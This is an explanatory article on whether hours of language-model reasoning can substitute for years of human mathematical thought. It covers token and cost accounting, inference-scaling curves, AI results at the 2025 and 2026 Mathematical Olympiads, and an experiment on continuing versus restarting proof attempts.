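# Extended reasoning over hours as a substitute for years of thought

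## What it means for a language model to think for hours

Extended reasoning means letting a language model work on a single problem for a long time before it answers. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. During 2025 and 2026, the companies that make these two products extended the working time from seconds to hours and then to days, and the models moved from school competition problems to open research questions. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

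Good mathematical research usually takes people months or years. A model that produces the same results in hours may have done the same thinking faster, or it may have done something different, such as trying far more possibilities than a person could. It is hard to tell which happened, partly because an hour of machine thinking isn't a fixed amount of work.

### How the work proceeds

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, according to the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. It writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it processes the text so far using its weights, the many numbers fixed by training. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

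A reasoning model writes a long stretch of text for itself, called its chain of thought, before it answers. When a model thinks for longer, it mostly spends the extra time writing more of this text. OpenAI doesn't show these tokens as part of the answer but does bill for them, so a short reply can be expensive. They also take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. When a job outgrows the window, the working record is usually replaced with a shorter summary, which is called compaction.

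Most of the long runs of 2026 used agents. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It might write and run a program, search the literature or save a file, and then it reads the result and decides what to do next. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, is an especially useful tool for mathematics. Lean rejects a faulty step immediately, whereas a mathematician working on paper might build on it for a month.

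A model's weights normally stay fixed while it reasons, even for hours. The newsletter Import AI quotes a start-up, Noeri, as saying that most AI is "trained once and then frozen". Noeri works on test-time training, which does change the weights while the model works. Without it, anything the model finds out along the way, such as a useful lemma or a dead end, exists only as text in its context window or in files it can reopen. If that text is deleted, the model is exactly as it was before it started, whereas a person who had spent a year on a problem would still remember much of what she learned if she lost her notes.

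Developers can extend a model's thinking time sequentially or in parallel. Sequential thinking extends one attempt, so that later steps can draw on earlier ones. Parallel thinking runs several attempts at the same time and then picks an answer, often by majority vote. A hundred one-hour attempts add up to a hundred hours of thinking, but if they exchange nothing, no line of thought lasts longer than an hour.

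Voting helps, but less than the number of voters would suggest, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried to make the mistakes differ by giving each voter a different strategy. The test used 50 olympiad-level problems, with a limit of five hours on one graphics chip. Every variant failed, across three models and more than 23 experiments. Random variation between attempts had already made the errors about as independent as they would get, and the weaker strategies lost more accuracy than they gained.

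Sometimes people carry information from one attempt to the next. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions. OpenAI's model had no memory of its earlier attempts, but the company disclosed that its staff sometimes suggested "retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts".

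### Three ways to count an hour

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results at once. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used computing power equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's expensive consumer tier. The three hours measure computation, not elapsed time. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) convert this figure to "very roughly" 1 to 20 million tokens and, more roughly still, to between $100 and $1,000. Even a careful conversion to tokens or dollars is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or twenty.

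The person waiting cares about clock time, which depends on the speed of the chips and on how many copies run at once. A hundred agents working in parallel do a hundred agent-hours of work in one hour of clock time.

Token counts measure how much a model wrote, regardless of the hardware. Holmes and Schmitt (2026) use them for this reason in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, and they include failed attempts in the count. They calculate tokens per solution by dividing the total tokens from all attempts on a problem by the number of successful attempts. Suppose two attempts succeed at 100,000 tokens each and two fail at 250,000 each. The result is 350,000 tokens per solution, although each successful attempt used only 100,000. The difference in length is realistic, since the median failed attempt in their data was about two and a half times as long as the median successful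 one. A report that gives only the length of the successful attempt can therefore leave out most of the tokens used.

Measuring a model's thinking in money accounts for the model's size, since a token from a large model costs more to produce than one from a small model. But prices also change for commercial reasons, and a lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper answer, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and write different amounts of it.

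How many tokens would a year of human thought be? Suppose someone thinks in words, at 150 a minute (about the pace of speech), for 8 hours a day and 250 days a year:

150 × 60 × 8 × 250 = 18 million words

18 million ÷ 0.75 = 24 million tokens

By this estimate, the 1 to 20 million tokens used to produce an average OpenAI result correspond to between two working weeks and ten months of uninterrupted inner speech.

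This number is unreliable, because nobody keeps up an inner monologue for eight hours a day and much of the thinking that matters in mathematics isn't verbal. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, a mathematician's account of what AI may do to the field, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem of his that was easy to prove and even easy to state. The hard part, which a word count would mostly miss, was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding the definitions that made it simple.

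Tokens also differ in value. Some contain the decisive idea, but many restate the problem, redo arithmetic or follow an approach that fails. The conversion does show that volume is not the obstacle, because a model can write a year's worth of a person's words for a sum that a university department could pay.

### Whether hours can replace years

In July 2025, just after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt cautioned against reading too much into the result. In a comment reproduced by Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), he wrote that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while research takes months or years. He listed long context, long-term planning and consistency among the likely obstacles. His answer to whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers,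 was clearly on the horizon was "Obviously not." In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and checked by Lean.

A smaller sign came earlier, in March 2026, when the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had just solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026).

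So hours of model reasoning can at least sometimes replace weeks of human work, and probably much more. How much more seems to depend on what people spend those years doing. Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, distinguished three cases in a June 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Grant Sanderson*). A solution may come from connecting two existing fields, from sustained effort along a very long chain of reasoning, or from a new theory.

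A model's most obvious advantage is in finding connections between fields. Sanderson's example is a chance conversation in which the physicist Freeman Dyson recognized the number theorist Hugh Montgomery's formula about the Riemann hypothesis from the study of atomic nuclei. A person needs years to master one such field and some luck to meet an expert in the other, while a model learns both in training. Models also have an advantage in work that takes sheer effort, where the token conversion is least misleading. But it's far from clear that writing faster shortens the work of developing new theory. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, used a link between elliptic curves and modular forms, and mathematicians had to build up both subjects before anyone could ask whether they were linked.

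Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that hours of reasoning don't substitute for years of thought, in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He argues that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for the way they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practice, and that language models don't do this. He compares it to a saxophone class in which each student gets one try. After a student's first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Patel's point is that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were.

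Patel grants that models do get better within a session. When he co-writes an essay with one, its suggestions start to improve after he has rewritten a few paragraphs, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. Summaries preserve only part of it. He has seen a coding agent undo an optimization they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a human does by 2032.

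In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen (2025) takes up Patel's question of why models that know so much had "yet to produce a genuine breakthrough". Branwen suggests that they lack two faculties. The first is learning. A frozen model is like a patient with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, and he knows of no such patient who ever produced a major novelty. The second is thinking that never stops. People can put a problem down, sleep, and see it differently when they return, an effect psychologists call incubation, but a model does nothing between prompts.

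As a remedy, Branwen proposes a background loop. A program draws two random items from a store of facts, a model looks for a non-obvious connection between them, a second model scores the result, and good connections go into the store. Nearly all the pairs would be useless. Branwen guesses that the loop would cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use.

Ryan Greenblatt, replying under Patel's essay, saw the gap between people and models as a difference of degree. In his view, people on the job notice when something went well or badly and adjust, while models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but were improving at both. In mathematics, Lean does much of the checking, which may be one reason progress came there first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expected the problem to be solved by the end of 2028, once AI sped up AI research.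 Opinion within the laboratories was also split. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. In a December 2025 follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expected gradual progress, with human-level learning perhaps five to ten years further off.

People disagree about whether a model's notes can substitute for changes to its weights. Steven Byrnes, in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that language models have limits here that human learning lacks, though he warns readers not to infer that such models can never reach superintelligence. Suppose a model whose training text contained no linear algebra were given a textbook on the subject in its context window. A student with the same book would struggle for weeks, but by the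 end she would understand a sentence about eigenvectors at a glance, because her brain had changed. The model would process the last page with the same weights as the first. Optimists reply that the model could write itself better and better explanations and work from those. Settling the question would require a specially trained model.

The unit distance counterexample of May 2026 was a discovery by any ordinary standard, so Branwen's puzzle no longer stands. In the Sanderson interview, Patel said that it looked like the kind of connection he had been asking about. He then asked for new problems and new concepts, and admitted that he was "totally moving the goalpost." The diagnosis now looks wrong too, at least as a complete explanation. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, relays the company's statement that most of its October results came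 from one prompt to one agent, without months of practice or sleeping on the problem. A model that keeps no memory between sessions can apparently still make a discovery if the work fits into one session.

These results do less to undermine Patel's forecast, because it was about learning a job rather than proving theorems. They are also weak evidence about Branwen's idea of unprompted insight, because people chose the problems.

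### Signs of understanding that a reader can check

We can't tell from a solved problem how much anyone understood along the way. Here, "searching further" means trying more possibilities using existing ideas, and "building understanding" means producing something that makes later work easier.

The hunt for elliptic curves of high rank is an almost pure example of searching further. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent families of fractional solutions it has, and high ranks are very rare. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, by November 2026 people using AI had searched an estimated 10 billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32, up from a record of 29 two years earlier. All the new curves came from a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies introduced in 2006. Neither the people involved nor their AI systems seem to have produced an idea that would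 settle whether ranks can grow forever.

Five signs point the other way:

- Later steps use earlier findings. A lemma from the second hour does real work in the ninth. This is weak evidence alone, since a plain search also keeps track of what it has ruled out.
- Continuing beats restarting. If one ten-hour run does better than ten fresh one-hour runs, something useful has accumulated. Researchers can test this directly, and in 2026 some did, on olympiad problems.
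- The idea works on other problems. Elkies's construction passes easily, having yielded records for twenty years. Leech and colleagues ask of OpenAI's leading October results whether they enable follow-up work.
- Someone can shorten the proof and explain it. Sanderson suggests that the smallness of the concepts a proof needs might even serve as a measure.
- A new concept or construction appears, of the kind Bessis considers the real work of mathematics.

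A good explanation of a proof is evidence that the proof contained an idea, but only indirect evidence about what went on during the hours of reasoning, because the explanation may come later and from someone else. Mathematicians can accept a proof for decades without feeling that they know why the result is true. Sanderson cites Timothy Chow, who called forcing, a technique in set theory, an unsolved problem of exposition. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that his colleagues can't focus only on solving as many problems as possible, and must also check, explain and understand proofs.

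New concepts are the strongest sign, but they take the longest to recognize. Around 1770, Joseph-Louis Lagrange began to study equations through the symmetries of their solutions, but he solved nothing that way. Évariste Galois developed the idea further, and reviewers rejected his papers. By Sanderson's account, about a century passed between Lagrange's hunch and anything resembling modern group theory, and the uses in particle physics came later still. A concept that a model introduced in 2026 could be just as hard to recognize, so the lack of an acknowledged one so far is only weak evidence that none exists.

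## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: from seconds of reasoning to hours

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by spending more on training. In September of that year, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. The company had taught o1 to work through a long chain of thought by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs so that it produces more like them. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high school students, while the company's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12%. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and a learned scoring function that picked from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

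ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that the extra thinking made o1 much slower. It took 70 hours on 400 visual puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o.

The announcement also included a chart that suggested developers could scale up thinking time as they had scaled up training. It plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the computing power used for thinking, and the points lay close to a straight line. But the computing-power axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power by roughly the same factor.

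### What a straight line costs

OpenAI left the numbers off that axis. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimated that it covers a hundredfold increase in thinking, over which accuracy climbs from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, every ten points of accuracy multiply the thinking by about 2.15, the sixth root of 100. If we suppose that 20% accuracy takes one minute per problem, the rest follows:

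| Accuracy | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per problem | 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | 22 | 46 | 100 |

The first ten points took a little over a minute, and the last ten took 54 minutes. The line can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and Ord thinks it is the middle of an S-shaped curve.

Compute requirements that multiply like this are typical of brute force, as Ord had pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He compared o1's chart with curves from an experiment in which researchers ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution, and those curves looked just as straight.

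Repetition alone could produce such a line. If a model has a one in ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 22 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success. If its chance is one in a million, a thousand attempts give it a 0.1% chance. On a test whose problems are spread evenly between those extremes on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly the same number of additional problems.

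So we can't tell from the shape of o1's curve whether the model was building understanding or only searching further. Ord guessed that it did better than brute force, because otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop. He wanted to see a steeper line, or one that levelled off higher. As an example, he reproduced a chart from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, of scores on machine learning research tasks under different time limits. The human line was steeper than those of the language models, including o1's preview version, which means that people gained more from extra time than those models did.

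Ord also argued that the main benefit of reinforcement learning had been to make long chains of thought useful. In one comparison the chains grew about thirtyfold, and the added length contributed much more than the training did at a fixed length. He concluded that thinking time gives a model longer to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The post *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* adds that a bigger task takes more tokens because there is more to do, as it would for a person, so a model that writes ten times as much on a problem ten times as long hasn't hit diminishing returns.

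### Two sessions of four and a half hours

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write full proofs for three problems, each worth up to seven points. In 2025 three OpenAI researchers, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, spent about two months preparing an experimental general reasoning model for the contest. They trained it with reinforcement learning on work that is hard to grade automatically, such as proofs, and toward the end they raised its thinking time from minutes to hours. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Hsu said the longer thinking time gave "surprising gains" on their internal tests and first made her think gold was within reach.

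The model worked under the students' time limits, without the internet or any tools. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold medal threshold. Three former medalists hired by OpenAI graded each proof and agreed on all of them. Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes Brown as saying that o1 thought for seconds, the company's Deep Research agent for minutes, and the new model for hours. Wei, whose announcement appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, instead compared how long problems take top human solvers: about 0.1 minutes for one from GSM8K, a set of grade school exercises, 1 minute for one from the harder MATH set, 10 for the AIME, and 100 for the Olympiad. A problem that takes a student 100 minutes may take a model far more or far less time,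 though the two scales are easily confused.

An advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also scored 35 points, and the Olympiad's own coordinators graded its proofs. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe a system that explores several solutions at once and combines them before it answers. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on Olympiad technique.

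A year earlier, Google's specialized systems had needed two to three days of computation to score 28 points, after experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean. Gemini scored higher in 4.5 hours a day, so the improvement evidently didn't come from running longer.

OpenAI used parallel thinking too. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown confirmed that the system had a multi-agent component but wouldn't give details. Neither company disclosed how many attempts ran in parallel, how many tokens they used or what they cost. The critic Gary Marcus asked OpenAI about the cost per problem and got no answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The organizers told reporters that they could not confirm how much computing power the systems had used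 or whether people had intervened (Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*). Brown's "hours" is therefore a limit on elapsed time, from which readers can infer almost nothing about the total work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, gives a better idea of how much the added thinking helped. When the testing site MathArena ran public models on the same six problems, Gemini came first with only 13 points, even though the procedure generated 32 answers and selected the best. Its chain of thought could not exceed 32,768 tokens, which Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025* calls too few for a typical Olympiad problem. Other researchers then split the work into stages so that the model could continue its work with a new token limit each time, and it solved five problems without further training. Their prompts included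 hints, according to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that continuing one line of thought helped more than choosing among many short ones, which researchers tested more carefully in 2026.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 contest happened to be a bad test of the models that reached gold. On the difficulty scale of Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, the five problems the models solved rated between 5 and 25, easy to medium, and the sixth rated 50, which he calls "brutal". Earlier systems had solved problems harder than the five. Epoch AI considered reliability the real advance, since each model had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

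On the first problem, hours of reasoning replaced an insight because there was a longer way to reach the same conclusion. The problem concerns lines that cover a triangular array of points. A person can see that, in any large case, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Both models reached this conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI guesses that they couldn't picture the triangle and needed more thinking time to find another method.

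### The sixth problem

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2112. The obvious approach, leaving the diagonal uncovered, takes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4048 tiles, because each row needs a tile on each side of its uncovered square, except the first and last rows, which need only one each.

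OpenAI's researchers, in Hsu's words, "threw a lot of compute at problem six". They kept seeing remarks such as "Seems hard" in the model's chain of thought, and it eventually gave no answer. Wei told Sequoia Capital that he doubted he could have solved the problem even with months to think and a big hint. In his experience, the models did well on problems that take many small steps and worse on combinatorics, which often needs a leap. The staged version of Gemini 2.5 Pro got no further than 4048.

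The failure alone doesn't show whether the model lacked time or lacked an idea. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Reasoning*, came closer to separating the two. They gave the problem to GPT-5, which confidently answered 4048. They then told it to work out small cases with code, and it found that its formula was wrong, because the formula gave 6 tiles for a grid of side 4, which needs only 5. Its next guess was (3n − 1)/2, rounded down, for a grid of side n. This fits every case up to 8 but gives the wrong answer, 3037, for the grid in the problem.

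At this point a person noted that 2025 is 45 squared and suggested trying grids whose side n is a perfect square. GPT-5 found that the best arrangements for these grids stagger the gaps in blocks and use n + 2√n − 3 tiles. For n = 2025 this gives 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2112. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then proved that no arrangement uses fewer tiles, by finding that many squares, no two of which can share a tile.

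The second guess first fails at n = 9, where it predicts 13 tiles but 12 are enough. Exhaustive computer search becomes impractical by n = 16. A model that only collected more cases would therefore have had very few that pointed to the right formula, and would have needed a reason to focus on them. A single sentence supplied that reason, and GPT-5 evidently knew enough mathematics to use the idea once it was given.

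The experiment somewhat overstates the models' ability. The solution had been public for months, so whoever suggested perfect squares may have known that they mattered, and the successful run followed many failed ones. GPT-5 could also run code, which OpenAI's Olympiad model could not. Even so, the result is consistent with the probabilities of repeated attempts. If a model almost never thinks of looking at squares, ten times as much thinking leaves it almost as unlikely to succeed, while a small change in where it looks can make success likely. Training can also strengthen the habit of looking at special cases, so later models may find ideas that the 2025 models missed.

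Giving no answer had some value, because a long but faulty proof takes an expert hours to check, and earlier models had produced many of them. Brown described a Stanford mathematician who sent him the same problem whenever a new reasoning model came out. The 2025 model was the first to recognize that it couldn't solve the problem.

### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 out of 42 at that year's Olympiad. The model was the lightest of three in its family, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, in The Standard, reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a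 time limit. Seven of the 666 students had full marks. The investor Deedy Das then tried the problems on four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42.

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the 2026 problems and had the proofs graded blind. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above that year's gold threshold, for 12 cents (Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*). Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much, or roughly $17. Nobody outside the two companies knows what gold cost in 2025, so we can't calculate how far the price fell, but the 12-cent result supports Epoch AI's reply to Ord. The low price also makes it hard to credit the perfect scores to thinking time alone. The models had had another year of training, and a better-trained model can need less thinking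 for the same problem.

### From contest problems to open ones

The organizers of a mathematics contest already have a solution to each problem, and they expect a talented teenager to be able to find one in an afternoon using methods a school student can know. A contestant who gets stuck therefore knows that a fairly short solution exists, while someone working on an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, whether current methods can settle it, or whether a week or a decade of work remains.

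Wei estimated that a research result takes the same sort of person about 1,500 hours, a thousand times as long as an Olympiad problem. The o1 curve gives no reason to expect that a thousandfold increase in thinking would take a model from Olympiad problems to research results, since it covered only a hundredfold range, on exam questions with short answers. Brown added the practical difficulty that testing a model's performance with 1,500 hours of thinking requires running it for 1,500 hours, or about two months.

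OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture came in May 2026, two months before the first perfect Olympiad scores by AI systems, although Wei's ladder of human solving times suggests that AI systems should master the Olympiad long before they solve open problems. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best AI system in a new round of the First Proof challenge in June solved only 6 of 10 unseen research-level problems.

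The ladder misleads partly because the number of years a problem has been open doesn't measure how many hours people have spent on it. Generations of specialists have tried and failed to solve some old problems. Others have had only a few weekends of attention, or only needed a technique from another field, and these may be easier for a model than problem 6.

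## An olympiad experiment from 2026: continue an attempt or start again

When a model has worked on a problem for hours without solving it, as OpenAI's did on problem 6, its developers can let it continue or delete its working record and start again. Starting again throws away any correct partial proof in the record, but if the record contains only failed ideas, a fresh attempt loses little and might take a better direction.

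Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, compared continuing an attempt with starting again, using four models and 57 olympiad-level problems. The choice made little difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did better by continuing, and Muse Spark 1.2 did better by starting again.

### Long attempts, short attempts and attempts with a sketch

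Of the 57 problems, 35 came from 2026 contests and team selection tests, and 22 came from IMO-ProofBench Advanced, an existing set of hard proof problems. The researchers left out geometry because models turn it into algebra too long for a person to check.

The researchers measured thinking time in blocks of 200,000 tokens, counting both the chain of thought and any code the model wrote. A block is about two working days of a person's thinking, by the rough conversion to inner speech. Each run had eight blocks, or 1.6 million tokens. The researchers gave all eight to one attempt, or split them into two attempts of four blocks or eight attempts of one block. For Muse and GPT-5.5, they also tried four attempts of two blocks. Each model did three runs per problem in each arrangement, for a total of 171 runs per arrangement.

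During an attempt, the model wrote a proof, criticized it and revised it, over and over in the same session. It could run code, but it couldn't search the web or see the other attempts. A run with several attempts counted as a success if any of them produced a correct proof.

In a further set of runs, the model started with a sketch, at most 25 words long, of a strategy that works, and had eight blocks to turn it into a proof. One problem, from Romania's team selection test, asks whether there is an infinite sequence of positive integers in which every term, from some point on, equals the product of all earlier terms divided by their sum. The first step in the sketch was to show that each running total divides the cube of the total before it, so no new prime factors can appear. The sketch also included a way to prove that the power of each prime in the total eventually stops changing. Once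 every power has stopped changing, the total has too, which is impossible because each new term adds at least 1. GPT-5.5 turned this into a complete proof and replaced one of the three main steps in the reference solution with its own argument.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the proofs using a reference solution and was not told which model had written them. It gave 7 points for a complete proof, 6 or 5 for a proof with one or two minor slips, and 0 for anything else. The researchers counted a problem as solved if the proof scored 5 or more. A panel of Olympiad medalists then regraded 50 of the proofs and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 48 of them about whether the problem was solved.

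In both disagreements, the medalists accepted a proof that the model had rejected. They also accepted all 36 proofs it had passed, so the successes look trustworthy. The failures are less certain, because the sample contained only 14 rejected proofs and the model was wrong about 2 of them. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than reported.

### Two formulas for the value of more time

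The simplest assumption is that every block is a fresh chance to solve the problem. If a block succeeds with probability q, then K blocks all fail with probability (1 − q)^K, and so

success after K blocks = 1 − (1 − q)^K

Under this formula, it doesn't matter whether the eight blocks belong to one attempt or to eight.

The formula by Hasan and his co-authors separates discovery (finding a workable strategy) from execution (turning it into a complete proof). Let α be the chance that a model without a strategy finds one in the next block. Let ε(n) be the chance that, once it has found a strategy, it completes the proof within n blocks, counting the block of discovery as the first.

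To find its strategy in block k, the model has to miss k − 1 times and then succeed, which has probability α(1 − α)^(k−1). It then has K − k + 1 blocks left, including block k, in which to finish. The discovery could come in any block from 1 to K, so we add up the possibilities:

success after K blocks = the sum over k from 1 to K of α(1 − α)^(k−1) ε(K − k + 1)

Suppose that α is 0.1, and that ε is 0.3 for one block, 0.6 for two and 0.9 for three or more. A one-block attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. Here is what happens to a budget of eight blocks:

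| How the eight blocks are split | Chance that a given attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt of eight | 47% | 47% |
| Two attempts of four | 24% | 42% |
| Four attempts of two | 9% | 31% |
| Eight attempts of one | 3% | 22% |

The short attempts find strategies just as often, but they usually run out of time before finishing the proof. If the model always finished in the block where it found the strategy, so that ε(1) = 1, every row would show the same 57%, which is 1 − 0.9^8. The simple formula is therefore a special case of the longer one.

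Continuing matters more when discovery is rare. As α approaches zero, an attempt's chance of success approaches α times the sum of ε over its blocks. In the example, that sum is 0.3 + 0.6 + 6 × 0.9 = 6.3 for the long attempt and 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 for the eight short attempts combined. The long attempt is then 2.6 times as likely to succeed, compared with 2.2 times when α is 0.1.

But continuing isn't always better. The model may be unable to carry out most of the strategies it finds, so that ε stays at 0.3 however long it works. One long attempt then succeeds only 17% of the time, while eight restarts still reach 22%, because under the formula a model can replace its first workable strategy only by restarting.

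### How the four models behaved

The researchers estimated q from the one-block attempts and ε from the runs with a sketch. They then forecast how many of the longer, unaided runs would succeed, without using the results of those runs.

With a sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of its 171 proofs in the first block and only 6 more in the next seven, so it had almost no execution left to finish in the extra time. The simple formula predicted its long attempts well, with a typical error of 2.4 runs out of 171. Adding execution to the formula made the forecast slightly worse. For GPT-5.4, the typical error was about 4 runs with either formula.

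Opus completed 113 proofs in the first block and 153 by the eighth. For its long attempts, the simple formula was off by about 7.2 runs. The discovery and execution formula reduced the error to 3.7, and pooling information across problems, to make up for having only three sketched runs on each, reduced it to 2.9. Keeping ε at its first-block value raised the error from 3.7 to 19.5. So the GPT models behaved nearly as if each block were a fresh try, while Opus sometimes had a good strategy and needed more time to finish the proof.

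In practice the advantage was small. After each of the first seven blocks, the researchers compared one more block of the same attempt with one block of a new attempt. They counted how many successes a fixed rule would lose compared with making the better choice on each problem. For Opus, across all 57 problems, always continuing lost 2.2 successes per decision and always restarting lost 3.1. The difference was about as small for the two GPT models, but continuing was slightly better for GPT-5.4 and restarting was slightly better for GPT-5.5.

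The choice mattered much more for Muse. Always continuing lost 9.7 successes per decision, and always restarting lost 0.6. One likely reason is that Muse often stopped too soon. The rules let a model end an attempt after at least ten rounds if it found no gap in two self-critiques in a row. Muse stopped this way without having produced a correct proof in 38 of its 171 long attempts, which GPT-5.5 never did. Allowing more time doesn't help once a model has wrongly ended an attempt, but a new attempt might go differently.

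### What carried over from the earlier work

A smaller experiment best shows how useful an unfinished attempt is. The researchers took attempts that had not solved their 2026 problem after three blocks, or 600,000 tokens, and gave each one another block, either with no help or with the 25-word sketch. They compared these with fresh one-block attempts that had the sketch from the start.

| Model | Unsolved attempts | Solved with one more block | Solved with one more block and a sketch | Solved by a fresh block with a sketch |
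| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 8 | 29 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 71 | 1 | 17 | 34 |

Most of these attempts evidently lacked an idea more than time. On problem 6, for example, GPT-5 lacked one until somebody mentioned perfect squares. The help came from the content of the sketch, since a sketch for a different problem didn't help any of the models.

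The last two columns are more surprising. Having already spent 600,000 tokens on a problem made almost no difference to how well the GPT models and Opus used the sketch, and Muse succeeded with it only half as often as in a fresh attempt. If the earlier work had given the models a better understanding of the problem, they should have used the sketch better than fresh attempts did. The earlier attempts had all failed, so they may have been less useful to build on than successful ones. Still, Opus's gain from continuing looks like progress on a particular proof rather than an understanding of the problem that would carry over to a different approach.

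We can't conclude from the formula that the models were only searching, because it assumes that discovery is memoryless, meaning that α is the same in the eighth block as in the first. A model that was building understanding would find strategies more easily as it went on, so α would rise. The researchers tested the assumption by letting the chance of discovery shrink by a fixed factor in each block. The best factor was between 0.97 and 1 for the GPT models and Opus, and 0.69 for Muse. But the test allowed only for a constant or falling chance. GPT-5.4's estimate was exactly 1, the highest value allowed, and a rising chance would have produced the same estimate.

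Block size also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained a great deal from continuing its attempts at the 2025 Olympiad problems, but its token limit for each stage was only about a sixth of a block. A proof that takes 100,000 tokens fits within one block of this experiment, so progress made inside the block isn't counted as a benefit of continuing. GPT-5.5 may build on its earlier work a great deal within its first 200,000 tokens.

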